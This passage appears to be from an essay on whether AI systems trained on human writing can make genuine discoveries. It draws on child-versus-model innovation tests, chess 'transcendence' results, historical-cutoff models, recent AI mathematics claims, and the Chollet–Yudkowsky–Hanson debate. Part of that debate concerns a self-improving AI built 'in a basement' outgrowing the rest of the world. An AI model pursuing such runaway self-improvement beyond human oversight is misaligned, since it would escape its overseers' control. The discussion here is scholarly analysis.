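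Another problem is that experiments are usually slower than simulated games. AlphaGo Zero's first version played 4.9 million games in three days. If each game had been an hour-long experiment, a laboratory running one at a time would have needed about 560 years. A system could run many experiments at once, and it could learn more from each one, as people do. People made each major discovery in physics with far fewer than 4.9 million careful experiments.

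Results in games show that a machine that starts with random weights can go beyond everything people know about a subject, provided the subject has fixed rules and an easy, reliable way to check results. No machine is known to have built a broad science without learning from human examples. The strongest recent results in mathematics don't count, because they come from models that first trained on human text. But the lack of an example is weak evidence that it can't happen, because hardly anyone has tried. Companies that want an AI scientist have little reason to make it rediscover arithmetic when they can train it on human writing.

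## Whether learning from human records sets a permanent limit

Nearly every AI system that might do new science was first trained on human writing. Some critics conclude that such systems can only rearrange human knowledge and never add to it, but they conflate three different gaps between a machine and humanity.

The gap of origin is the historical fact that the system started from human records, while humanity as a whole didn't. There is a gap of ability if the system can't yet add new concepts to the ones it learned. There would be a gap of ceiling, the only one of the three that is a permanent limit, if neither the system nor any successor that starts from human records could ever add them.

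Nobody disputes that language models learn from human records, and there is decent evidence that they lack some human abilities. Neither point establishes a permanent limit. A chess player who learned every opening from books can still invent a new one, and a ten-year-old who can't add a concept to physics might do so at thirty. Inferring a permanent limit from a system's origin requires assuming that a learner can never get beyond the records it began with, while inferring one from what the system can't do now requires assuming that no change to its training, design or equipment would help. Either assumption might be true, but each needs its own evidence.

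### Scientists began from human records too

Einstein learned the theory of electromagnetism partly from a textbook by August Föppl. When he needed the geometry of curved spaces for general relativity, his friend Marcel Grossmann led him to work by Bernhard Riemann and others from decades earlier. Every other modern scientist also started by learning what earlier people had found. Science has kept advancing this way, so learning from human records does not in itself set a permanent limit on what can be discovered.

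Humanity's knowledge grew only because individual people learned what was already known and some of them added to it. Civilization was built by this ability to improve on inherited knowledge, and learning from human records doesn't stop a machine from having that ability. The natural objection is that a whole AI system should be compared with humanity as a whole, which had no such records to start from. This is right about humanity's origin, but it doesn't change how human knowledge grew afterward.

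The comparison with Einstein doesn't show that a machine could have started with almost no inherited knowledge, as people did. Language models need far too much text for that. People speak roughly 16,000 words a day, so a band of 150 early humans would have taken about 1,100 years to say a trillion words, and developers typically train a model on several trillion. A child in the same band could learn the language in a few years. The comparison therefore helps only with the sealed room that educated mathematicians enter, not the one that starts with small children.

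Einstein also learned from more than records. Before he could read, he had spent years pushing things, dropping them and seeing what happened. Some psychologists think that innovation depends on this kind of contact with the world, and that a system trained on text lacks such contact.

### Teapots, rulers and blickets

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik has made the best-known version of this argument. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) describes language models as cultural technologies, like writing, print and libraries. These technologies pass on what people have discovered, but progress also requires someone to make discoveries by forming a theory of the world, acting on it and changing it when the results don't fit. The paper argues that children do this and that nothing in a language model's training is designed to achieve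 it.

They tested the difference by giving 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models a series of everyday problems. One was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. People associate the ruler with a compass, but the teapot has a round base to trace. The imitation task was to choose the object that went best with the usual tool, and the innovation task was to choose the one that would do the job.

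| | Imitation: what goes with the tool | Innovation: what would do the job |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

The last score is below the one-third that a model would get by choosing at random among three objects. The model must have strongly favored the wrong object, probably because words like "compass" and "ruler" so often appear together. This is good evidence that it relied on association. The evidence from GPT-4 is much weaker. It trailed the children by 9 points, which is less than twice the standard error of the difference, so the gap could be due to chance. OpenAI released text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 within about four months of one another, so whatever limited the oldest of them did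 not last long.

The team's other task used a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called blickets, are on it. Some machines needed only one blicket and others needed a combination. By trying blocks on the machine, four-year-olds worked out which kind they had and which blocks were blickets. The researchers then described the children's trials in words to several language models, which failed to find the rule. The word "blicket" was meant to stop anyone relying on what they had heard before, but some of the models cited the team's published articles as the source of their answers.

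These results are now out of date. GPT-6 Astra has since worked out the unexplained rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games, which is much harder than working out how a blicket detector works. Yiu and colleagues allowed for such progress by ending their paper's full title with "(Yet)".

Yiu and colleagues' argument about training has held up better than their scores. A model that only predicts text does equally well by predicting a popular mistake or a popular truth. If most of its training text said that heavy things fall faster than light ones, it would learn to say so. But developers no longer train models only to predict text. When training rewards a model for writing a program only if the program passes its tests, the reward depends on whether the program works, not on what people have said about it. Yiu and colleagues exempted from their argument reinforcement-learning systems that build a model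 of the world from their own actions, although they found the ones they tested very limited.

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) extended the argument from libraries to markets and bureaucracies. A market price summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know, though none of them knows all of it. In their view, a large model does something similar for written culture, and making it bigger won't turn it into an intelligent agent. They also expect such models to be least accurate where examples are rare or the situation is entirely new, which is where discoveries happen. Cosma Shalizi (2025), a statistician and co-author, has called language models "a new form of information retrieval". *AI as Social Technology*, a later essay, says that treating them as self-motivated agents in the making is a category error.

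However, this is not an argument for a permanent limit. Farrell and colleagues say that nothing in principle prevents an artificial system from discovering truths about the world, since human brains do it. They thought in early 2025 that all such systems were very far from human abilities, but that claim is about a gap in ability and about particular designs.

The comparison with a library also fits some uses of a model better than others. Someone who asks for help with a cover letter is drawing on thousands of earlier ones, but someone who asks a model to choose the next experiment or find a new proof needs something that can't be looked up in a library.

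Even retrieval can produce new knowledge if it connects records that no one person has read together. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of medical papers described how fish oil affects the blood, and another described related blood problems in people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers go numb and white in the cold. Hardly anyone had cited both. He suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small clinical trial later supported the idea for one form of the condition. Farrell and colleagues think large models might find many more connections like this, including some that no person could see.

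### How a student can outplay its teachers

In one narrow case, there is a proof that a learner can't get beyond its records. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, consider a model that imitates a group of k experts perfectly. Asked for a chess move, it behaves as if it picked one of the experts at random and played what that expert would play. Its average reward, R, is then the average of theirs:

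$$R(\text{model})=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(\text{expert}_i)\;\le\;\max_i R(\text{expert}_i)$$

An average can't be higher than the highest number that goes into it, so the model can't outplay the best expert, however much data it has.

The proof doesn't apply if the model samples at a low temperature, which favours its most probable moves. At temperature τ, the model raises each probability to the power 1/τ before rescaling.

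Suppose, with invented numbers, that a position has seven legal moves, and that players find the best one 40 per cent of the time and otherwise scatter evenly, 10 per cent to each of the other six. A perfect imitator also finds the best move 40 per cent of the time. At a temperature of one half, this becomes

$$\frac{0.4^2}{0.4^2+6\times0.1^2}=\frac{0.16}{0.22}\approx 73\%$$

and at a temperature of one quarter, it is 98 per cent. In effect, the players vote on the move. Their mistakes are all different, so the mistakes lose.

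Zhang and colleagues tested this by training small transformers to predict the next character in the written record of a chess game, using a database of about a billion games from the website Lichess. The models were never shown a board or told the rules. One was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The researchers then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three of its weaker settings.

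The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. A player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score about 95 per cent, so the model trained on the weaker group was much better than any of the players it learned from. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, presumably ones where a weak player is likely to blunder.

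The model trained on players rated up to 1500 got no better than the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players agree with one another more. They found less variety in the stronger group's moves in common positions. A player rated 1000 may be something like a 1500 player who makes a lot of random mistakes, but random mistakes alone don't explain the gap between a 1500 player and a 2000 player.

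Voting can also make things worse. If 40 per cent of players find the best move and the other 60 per cent all make the same mistake, a temperature of one half reduces the share of best moves from 40 to 31 per cent. A model that learned only in this way could remove people's individual mistakes, but it would repeat their shared mistakes even more often than they did. Many of the important mistakes in the history of science were shared. Zhang and colleagues say that their result is not evidence that a model could find solutions beyond any human expert.

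Better evidence against a ceiling comes from the original AlphaGo, which began by imitating human games and then improved by playing against itself. In its second game against Lee Sedol, it played a stone on the fifth line from the edge, a move that commentators first took for a mistake. AlphaGo estimated that a human player would choose that move about one time in ten thousand. So it had a good model of what people do and had learned from other evidence that they were wrong. The rules of Go supplied that evidence, and most subjects have no source as convenient.

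### Models that stop at a date

A more direct test of what a system can add to its records is to give it records that end just before a known discovery. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model only on material from 1911 or earlier and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

In a fuller version of the test, a committee would choose a breakthrough that the developers didn't know about in advance. Experts would then act as the model's research assistants. If it asked for an experiment that was possible at the time, they would give it the known result or run the experiment. The hard part would be describing the unsolved problem fairly. A question that mentions only the speed of light and moving clocks reveals part of Einstein's solution, because in 1905 nobody knew to concentrate on those facts.

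Several teams have now built models with old enough libraries.

| Model | Training text ends | Weights | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1905 | 1905 | 3.3 billion | about 40 billion |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946, in different versions | 4 billion | 80 billion |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion |

Keeping later information out of a model trained on historical texts is surprisingly difficult. Digitised books have modern introductions and wrong dates. Developers who want the model to answer questions usually train it on example conversations, and examples written by a modern chatbot introduce modern ideas. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by restricting the example answers for TypewriterLM to vocabulary from the historical documents. They also tested the model on 2,344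 dated events.

Researchers can check for leaks by measuring the average probability a model assigns to each word of a text. This should fall when the text describes events after the cutoff. But a later text might also be harder to predict because its style is different, so researchers compare the result with that of a modern model. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese, uses an alternative. Its test material includes long annals, compiled after the cutoff, that record events year by year from both before and after it. The earlier and later entries are similar in kind, so it is easier to tell whether the events themselves are harder for the model to predict.

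None of these models has produced relativity, and their most interesting results are much smaller. Talkie-1930's developers showed it a few short programs in Python, a programming language created about sixty years after its newest training text, and asked it to write others. It solved a few of the simplest problems. In one case, given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter along the alphabet, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. That is a tiny step, but it shows some grasp of an inverse operation in a notation new to the model.

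Michael Hla built GPT-1900, a close relative of *GPT-1905*, to see whether it could anticipate modern physics. He thought it was too small to reason much, but reported that when he described landmark experiments to it, its output sometimes included the idea that light comes in definite quantities of energy. This result calls for caution because Hla knew which experiments mattered, and a reader who knows the right answer will notice it among many wrong ones. Newton had also described light as a stream of particles two centuries earlier, so the model's training text already contained a similar idea.

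Failure would be hard to interpret too. These models are small and trained on little text. TypewriterLM's training text is about 1 per cent or less of what a modern model is trained on. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a similar project in Polish, found 3.1 billion words from before 1918. Much of the physics that Einstein relied on appeared in German journals, while GPT-1905 was trained on English books and newspapers. A modern model with three billion weights would also be unlikely to make a major discovery in physics, so if GPT-1905 can't, the cutoff date of its training text probably isn't the reason.

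The choice of cutoff year also matters. Hendrik Lorentz published the central equations of special relativity in 1904, and Henri Poincaré discussed the principle of relativity that year, so a model whose training data stops in 1905 could have had most of the mathematics. In 1907 Einstein had the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and in 1911 he used it to predict that the sun bends starlight. Training data that ended in 1911 would therefore contain the starting point of general relativity in Einstein's own words. The model would still have to find the field equations, which took Einstein four more years and several failed attempts.

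Testing a model on invented science avoids some of these problems. *Can an AI scientist really discover knowledge*, from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes a test in which researchers make up hidden rules and a model has to uncover them by designing experiments with fictitious instruments. Because the rules are invented, the answers can't be in any existing text. But people have to think of the rules first, so this tests whether a model can find an unfamiliar law, not whether it can find one that no human would have imagined.

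### New results

In a 1952 letter to his friend Maurice Solovine, Einstein drew a picture of how he thought science worked. Experience is at the bottom and the axioms of a theory are at the top. Logic leads down from the axioms to particular predictions, which people can compare with experience. But no logical path leads up, so the scientist has to leap from experience to the axioms. A new result usually comes from the part where logic works and answers a question people could already ask, whereas a new concept lets them ask questions they couldn't have stated before.

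Current systems are producing new results. In early 2026 the physicist Andrew Strominger and his colleagues were studying gluons, the particles that carry the force holding atomic nuclei together. Physicists had sometimes presumed that a certain kind of gluon interaction couldn't happen because its amplitude, which determines its probability, was zero. The team found conditions in which the amplitude wasn't zero, and worked it out by hand for up to six gluons. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified the very complicated expressions they got, noticed a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. An internal OpenAI model then found a proof of the formula after about twelve hours.

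Strominger had been stuck on the proof. He told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that for a moment he felt he was working with a creative person, though he added that this was psychological. According to a research roundup from Anthropic (2026), people had identified the problem, and the model simplified and generalised. The roundup also noted that the main result, that the amplitude isn't zero, would have been interesting without the tidy formula. This seems the right way to divide the credit, since the formula was new and useful but people had already decided what to investigate.

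Open problems posed by other people give a cleaner test, provided they really are open. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand, which Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found solutions other mathematicians had already published. The literature search was helpful, and it is what one would expect if Gopnik's argument is right.

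Models have since gone further. The research organisation Epoch AI tests models on 68 Erdős problems that no human had solved. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them within the fixed budget, and reportedly five over all attempts. Two is about 3 per cent, but the typical professional mathematician would score zero. Terence Tao, who has helped to keep a public record of AI work on Erdős problems, has warned that they vary enormously in difficulty, that some have had hardly any attention, and that people report successes far more readily than failures. Epoch's fixed set addresses the selective reporting, since everyone can see how many problems the model failed to solve.

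The largest collection of claims came in October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. OpenAI's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, came from the same model. One manuscript concerns the region in which the Riemann zeta function is known to have no zeros. Mathematicians have been enlarging that region since the 1890s because they use it to estimate how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Another manuscript claims to prove the Hodge conjecture for a special family of symmetrical shapes called CM abelian varieties. The general conjecture is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000, and even the special case would be a major theorem.

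The credibility of each of the 722 depends on who or what has checked it. Many come with proofs in Lean, so an expert only has to check that the Lean statement means what the English version says, which is usually much faster than checking the proof. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors, and the Hodge proof had not followed its standard procedure. These manuscripts are claims until specialists outside the company have checked the arguments, and the same applies to Navier–Stokes. Referees sometimes take years to check one long proof, so several hundred arriving on a single day are a problem even if all of them are right.

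Even if only a tenth of the manuscripts are correct and new, a system trained on human writing will have proved dozens of theorems that appear nowhere in its training data. We could then no longer defend the claim that such a system can only repeat what humans have written. It would still be unclear whether the system had added any concepts.

### Whose discovery was it?

Credit is harder to assign in biology. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen said it had already been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

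The two accounts may be compatible, since "helped" is a broad word. If the group had put the essential findings into its conversations with the model, then the model was closer to a colleague who has read the draft than to an independent discoverer. What Claude added would still matter, and one way to find out would be to compare what the researchers knew before and after each conversation. A better way would be to give the same model only the published literature and see whether it arrived at the system by itself. The episode shows why even an accurate announcement by the company that built the model is a poor source on what the model did.

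A small study by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), reduced that difficulty by using research that was still unpublished. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

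We would expect this result if the ability the agents lacked were discernment. They could carry out a plan, but people who knew the question well didn't think the resulting research was good enough. Still, two papers are a very small sample, and NeurIPS rejects most of what human researchers submit. The judges had also spent months on their own approach to the same question and may have been hard to please. The models were also not the strongest available by the autumn.

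### New concepts

Byrnes wrote in 2026 that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models, despite their achievements, had not been coming up with useful new conceptual frameworks. He attributes this to their frozen weights. That would also explain why the models do so well on problems that people have already posed, since the concepts needed to solve them are often in the training data.

He may well be right about the models he had in mind. But the lack of a recognised new concept is weaker evidence than it looks, because new concepts take a long time to recognise. Mathematicians were already asking which equations can be solved by a formula when Évariste Galois took up the question. He studied the ways of rearranging an equation's solutions and treated each collection of rearrangements as an object in itself, which he called a group. When he died in 1832, groups would have looked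 like a step in a proof. Joseph Liouville published Galois's main work in 1846, and the first textbook to treat groups thoroughly appeared in 1870. Groups are now used throughout mathematics and physics.

One of OpenAI's manuscripts could contain a step like that without anyone having noticed. It's equally possible that none of them does. A proof checker can't settle the question, because it accepts a clumsy proof that leads nowhere as readily as one that opens up a new subject. Mathematicians will find out mainly by seeing whether they start to use the model's definitions for other purposes.

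Games offer a quicker way to look for concepts in a machine. Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's inner workings for patterns that influenced its choice of chess moves but were not typical of human play. They kept the patterns that another network could learn from examples, then chose positions that illustrated them. Four leading grandmasters tried some of these positions and studied AlphaZero's preferred moves in others, and all four then did better on a new set. There was no comparison group, so practice may explain some of the improvement, but the grandmasters seem to have learned something about chess that no person had taught.

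AlphaZero learned without human games, so it doesn't show that a language model can form new concepts. It does show that having new concepts isn't unique to humans. A system that starts from human records can also learn from its own trials, as AlphaGo did. The difficulty is finding trials that reward a good concept. In chess, a player with a better idea wins more games, often within a day, but mathematicians have no equally quick way to tell whether a new definition was worth making.

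## Whether one system can do the work of a society

A machine that could do everything Galois's brain did would still lack the later mathematicians who developed his work on groups into a field of mathematics. Under Premise 3, a single system could have some equivalent of those mathematicians and of the time they took.

### Intelligence as a property of civilization

François Chollet, who measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, gave a well-known argument against this in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He was disputing the idea that an AI slightly cleverer than people would design a cleverer one, which would do the same in turn, until people could not catch up. Chollet replied that a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, other people, books and tools. On his account, most human intelligence is in civilization, so a better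 brain alone achieves little, much as speeding up a factory's conveyor belt doesn't by itself increase output.

Chollet pointed to children who grow up without human company and never develop human intelligence. He added that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken a language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. Even today, people with exceptionally high IQs don't solve problems in proportion to their scores. He thought that civilization as a whole might eventually build a superhuman AI, but that no AI could build a better one by itself.

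Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. He thinks isolated children are weak evidence. Human babies have always had people around them, so there was no selection for brains that could develop alone. Engineers might still build a mind that can, just as they build cars even though no animal evolved wheels.

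He also doesn't think that human geniuses mark the limit of what a mind can do alone. If an ability needs ten genes and half the population has each one, only about one person in a thousand has all ten. Evolution therefore can't easily build a complicated new ability that only a few people have, so geniuses have much the same brain as everyone else. John von Neumann's achievements tell us little about what a brain a hundred times larger could do.

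Yudkowsky mainly replied that Chollet's argument depends on a general rule that no single agent can get much further on any problem than civilization has. AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample, because it got much further at Go in three days. Yudkowsky saw no sharp distinction between Go and science, and pointed out that humanity also taught itself by a kind of self-play. But Go has a perfect external check on results, so Chollet could keep a narrower rule that covers only subjects without one.

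Evidence from homesigners suggests that Chollet is right about a single person, but his claim holds for a single AI system only if that system can't contain something like a civilization of its own.

### The box in the basement

The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar position by studying how economies grow. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their 2008 blog posts on the question and a transcript of a live debate from 2011. Yudkowsky thought that a small team might find a few deep insights and build an AI in a basement that would outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson thought the chance of this was small, but large enough to deserve somebody's attention.

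His main reason was that innovation rarely works that way. Hanson (2011), in *Debating Yudkowsky*, wrote that most of its value comes from many small improvements by a wide variety of users and builders. In the live debate he compared a mind to New York. Somebody could lay out a better city in the desert, with every subway line in the right place, but few people would move there, because New York's strength is the many people already doing particular things there. He thought a mind's power likewise comes mostly from a vast stock of particular knowledge, and only a little from its overall design.

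His historical example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built the first computer mouse and an early hypertext system in the 1960s, partly to get better at building such tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team never pulled far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky replied that the tools had improved only a small part of the work. If a tool makes typing 50 per cent more productive and typing contributes 5 per cent of the team's performance, the team improves by 2.5 per cent, which may not be enough to find the next improvement. He argued that an AI that improved its own thinking would improve the most important part of the work.

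Hanson accepted that machines would eventually do most of the world's thinking and that the economy might then grow much faster, but he doubted that it would all start in one place. He also said that a machine in a basement that had to rediscover from scratch what people already know would start far behind us, and would stay behind unless it had some almost inconceivable advantage at learning.

Hanson's objection still applies to a system with no human writing to learn from. The obvious answer is to give the system a large population of its own and plenty of time.

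### What copies can share

A data centre could run enough copies of an AI system to populate a society. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company staffed by copies of its best engineer, each with the original's skill and judgment. Some copies specialise, and a central model absorbs what they learn. The copies communicate by exchanging the numbers inside their networks instead of words, so they lose almost no information. Patel gave only a 25 per cent chance that such firms will work roughly this way.

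Part of it already happens whenever developers train a large model. They spread copies over thousands of chips, give each copy different text, and calculate how that text would change the weights. Then they average the changes and apply the result to every copy:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\eta\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}g_k$$

Here K is the number of copies, $g_k$ is the change computed from copy k's text, and η sets the size of the step. Unlike students in a human school, each copy gets the benefit of what all the others read, though it has read only a tiny part of the text itself.

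Extra copies soon bring less, however. In 2018 Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found that the number of training steps a network needs is roughly

$$S=S_{\min}\left(1+\frac{B_c}{B}\right)$$

where B is the amount of data that all the copies together process in each step, and $B_c$ depends on the task. At $B=B_c$, training takes twice the minimum number of steps. With ten times as many copies it takes 1.1 times the minimum, so ten times the population learns less than twice as fast. Past that point, the copies are mostly working out the same change to the weights.

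Sharing gets harder once copies have learned separately for a while. In 2022 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues averaged the weights of several image-recognition networks that had started from the same trained model, and the averaged network often did better than the best of them. But when networks have learned very different skills, averaging can damage some of them, so Patel's central model would need a better method than averaging.

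Copies don't die, which may have drawbacks as well as benefits. In 2019, Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found that after a star researcher in the life sciences died early, scientists who hadn't worked with the star published about 8 per cent more in the star's areas, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. The operators of an AI system could get a similar benefit by starting some copies afresh, as Cook and colleagues did with their generations of agents, but they would first have to notice that the older copies were hindering new work.

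### What stopped being lost

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes our ancestors' leap ahead of other animals to a single change, which is that human culture began passing some of what individuals learned to the next generation. (The "sharp left turn" is a predicted leap of the same kind in AI.) In other animals, Pope says, what an individual learns over its life is lost when it dies, and only genetic changes are passed on.

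Pope estimates that if a brain updates itself twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in the generation it takes natural selection to make one. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches their descendants, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. The estimate assumes that a half-second of learning is worth as much as a generation of natural selection, and Pope thinks the learning is probably worth more.

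Pope concludes that AI won't make the same kind of leap, because AI training doesn't have the same waste to eliminate. Within a training run, a model keeps building on what it has already learned. Developers start each new model from random weights, but the runs grow so quickly that reusing the old ones would gain little. If every model used ten times as much computation as the one before, all the earlier runs together would use about a ninth as much as the latest.

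He was arguing about how suddenly AI will improve, but his account of history also bears on premise 3. If a society's main contribution is to preserve what its members learn, a system that keeps its weights already has most of what a society would provide.

This is more convincing for training than for deployment. A model with frozen weights might work out something useful in each of a million conversations and lose nearly all of it, like the animals in Pope's account, unless its developers collect the results and train on them.

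In *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, Jan Kulveit doubts Pope's history. Animals had ways to pass on what they had learned long before human culture. Many learn by imitating their parents, and beavers inherit dams. In two areas of a monkey's brain, about a tenth of the neurons fire both when the monkey does something and when it sees another do the same, which Kulveit takes as evidence of a large channel for imitation. If so much was to be gained and the channel was already open, he finds it suspicious that the gain was still there for humans to collect. (Monkeys are rather poor imitators, so those neurons may not be the channel he thinks they are.)

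He suggests that ideas themselves may have begun to evolve first, competing and spreading from brain to brain, and that this new kind of search led to fire, symbolic language and trade. In a deliberately silly example, he imagines that the first piece of culture was a magic spell 128 bits long. An animal could have plenty of capacity to learn the spell but never come across it.

According to AI Impacts, Hanson thinks that culture and language came from several modest improvements to the brain. He also thinks that culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, and large benefits after that.

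Our species is about 300,000 years old and spent about 96 per cent of that time without farming, which began about 12,000 years ago. People had capable brains and could teach their children, yet their technology improved very slowly. Then people in several parts of the world took up farming independently, perhaps because the climate had become warmer and steadier. Copies of an AI system might also go a long time without much progress, even if they could think and remember, and nobody knows enough about what held people back to be sure of preventing this.

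### How much computation people have used

A rough calculation gives some idea of how large a population would have to be. In 2020 the researcher Joe Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match what a human brain does, given the right software. A billion seconds is about 32 years, so one life comes to

$$10^{15}\times10^{9}=10^{24}\ \text{operations}$$

About 10¹¹ people have ever been born, for a total of 10³⁵ operations. Most of those people weren't trying to discover anything. Ten million researchers, roughly the number working today, would account for 10³¹ operations.

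As of September 2025, Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a training run was about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, for xAI's Grok 4. The table shows how many runs of that size would equal each human total. It also includes figures from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, the range Carlsmith considered plausible.

| Operations a second for one brain | One life | Ten million researchers | Everyone ever born |
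|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 0.00002 | 200 | 2 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 0.002 | 20,000 | 200 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 0.2 | 2 million | 20 billion |

On the middle estimate, one training run equals about 500 human lifetimes of thinking. Copies of the system can keep thinking after training. A data centre with 200,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would take about 1,600 years to do as much thinking as the ten million researchers. If its owners doubled the number of chips every year, it would get there in the eleventh year, but by then it would have about 200 million chips.

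I wouldn't put much weight on any of these figures, because the number of operations is a poor measure of discovery. To sort a million names, a computer needs about 500 billion comparisons if it compares every name with every other, but only about 20 million with a standard sorting method. That difference, a factor of 25,000, is larger than the gap between the training run and the ten million researchers. A machine with a much better way of learning than ours might need far fewer operations than people did, while one with a worse way might never succeed, however many it used.

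The human total also includes a lot of seeing, walking and sleeping, and of learning things other people already knew. Operations aren't interchangeable, either. In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky liked to point out that nine women can't produce a baby in a month. Similarly, a thousand mathematicians can't do in a day what one does in a thousand days if each step depends on the last.

He thought that speed would give machines an advantage here. A laptop's processor cycles about ten million times as fast as a neuron can fire, and a year of human thought would take 31 seconds at even a million times human speed. But processor speed doesn't measure speed of thought, and present language models write perhaps ten to a hundred times as fast as a person talks. That is still a useful advantage for work whose steps must be done in order.

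### A million copies of one opinion

Henrich's model of culture depends on learners who differ, and copies of a single model may differ too little. Suppose N advisers each estimate some quantity, with errors of the same typical size and a correlation of ρ between any two of them. Averaging their estimates is then only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

$$N_{\text{effective}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

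If the correlation ρ between advisers' errors is 0.1, a million advisers are worth about ten independent ones. Adding another million makes almost no difference, but halving the correlation would nearly double that number. People's errors are correlated too, since they go to the same schools and read the same books, so a large human crowd is worth far less than its size suggests.

Several studies from 2025 suggest that language models are alike even when different companies build them. Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked each of 25 models for a metaphor about time 50 times. Most of the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected if they had chosen at random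 among three wrong options. The more accurate models had more similar errors.

These were mostly models trained on much the same human writing. A population that learned from scratch wouldn't be similar for that reason, but it would still be similar if it began as copies of one network and pooled everything it learned. The perfect sharing in Patel's company might therefore be a drawback, because if every copy instantly adopts the best current theory, none is left working on the unpopular one that turns out to be right. Most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift for about half a century after he proposed it in 1912, but a few kept working on it until better evidence came from the sea floor.

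Criticism has the same problem. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Hangfan Zhang and colleagues tested five methods in which copies of a model debate an answer. The methods often did no better than asking one model several times and taking the most common answer, even when the debates used more computation. Using different models in the debate improved the results.

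Operators could therefore train some copies on different experiences, keep groups apart for a time, and reward critics for finding real faults. Much of this happens in human science without anyone planning it, because rivals have their own reputations to protect. In an AI system, a person or some part of the system would have to decide how much disagreement was worth the resources it required.

### Groups of agents at work

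In March 2025 Samuel Schmidgall and Michael Moor tested whether AI agents could build on one another's research. They set up small simulated laboratories of agents to find better ways of prompting a language model to solve 500 mathematics problems. At the start, the model solved 70.2 per cent. A laboratory without access to earlier papers stopped improving at about 74 per cent, while one with access reached 78.2 per cent. Three laboratories sharing an archive reached 79.8 per cent. Access to earlier papers therefore helped, but adding two more laboratories raised the score by only eight problems out of 500.

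Other groups have worked on biology. James Zou's laboratory at Stanford used a team of AI agents, with one acting as chief scientist, to design small antibody fragments against new variants of the COVID-19 virus. Human researchers made the 92 designs in the laboratory, and two bound better to recent variants. Google's AI co-scientist uses several agents to propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. A team at Imperial College London had spent years working out how certain pieces of DNA move between species of bacteria, and the system produced the same explanation in two days. The team hadn't published the explanation, but the system had access to an earlier paper of theirs that contained an important part of it.

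It is often unclear whether a group succeeds because its members work together or because it does more thinking. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that a lead agent with several helpers beat a single agent by 90 per cent on the company's own test of research tasks. In a related test, the amount of text the agents processed accounted for 80 per cent of the differences in performance.

A larger comparison from December 2025 separates the two better. Yubin Kim and colleagues tested 180 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents, giving groups and lone agents similar computing budgets. Science involves both work that can be split into parts and work in which each step depends on earlier ones. On a financial task of the first kind, a group with a coordinator did 81 per cent better than one agent. On a planning task of the second kind, every type of group did worse than one agent,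 by between 39 and 70 per cent.

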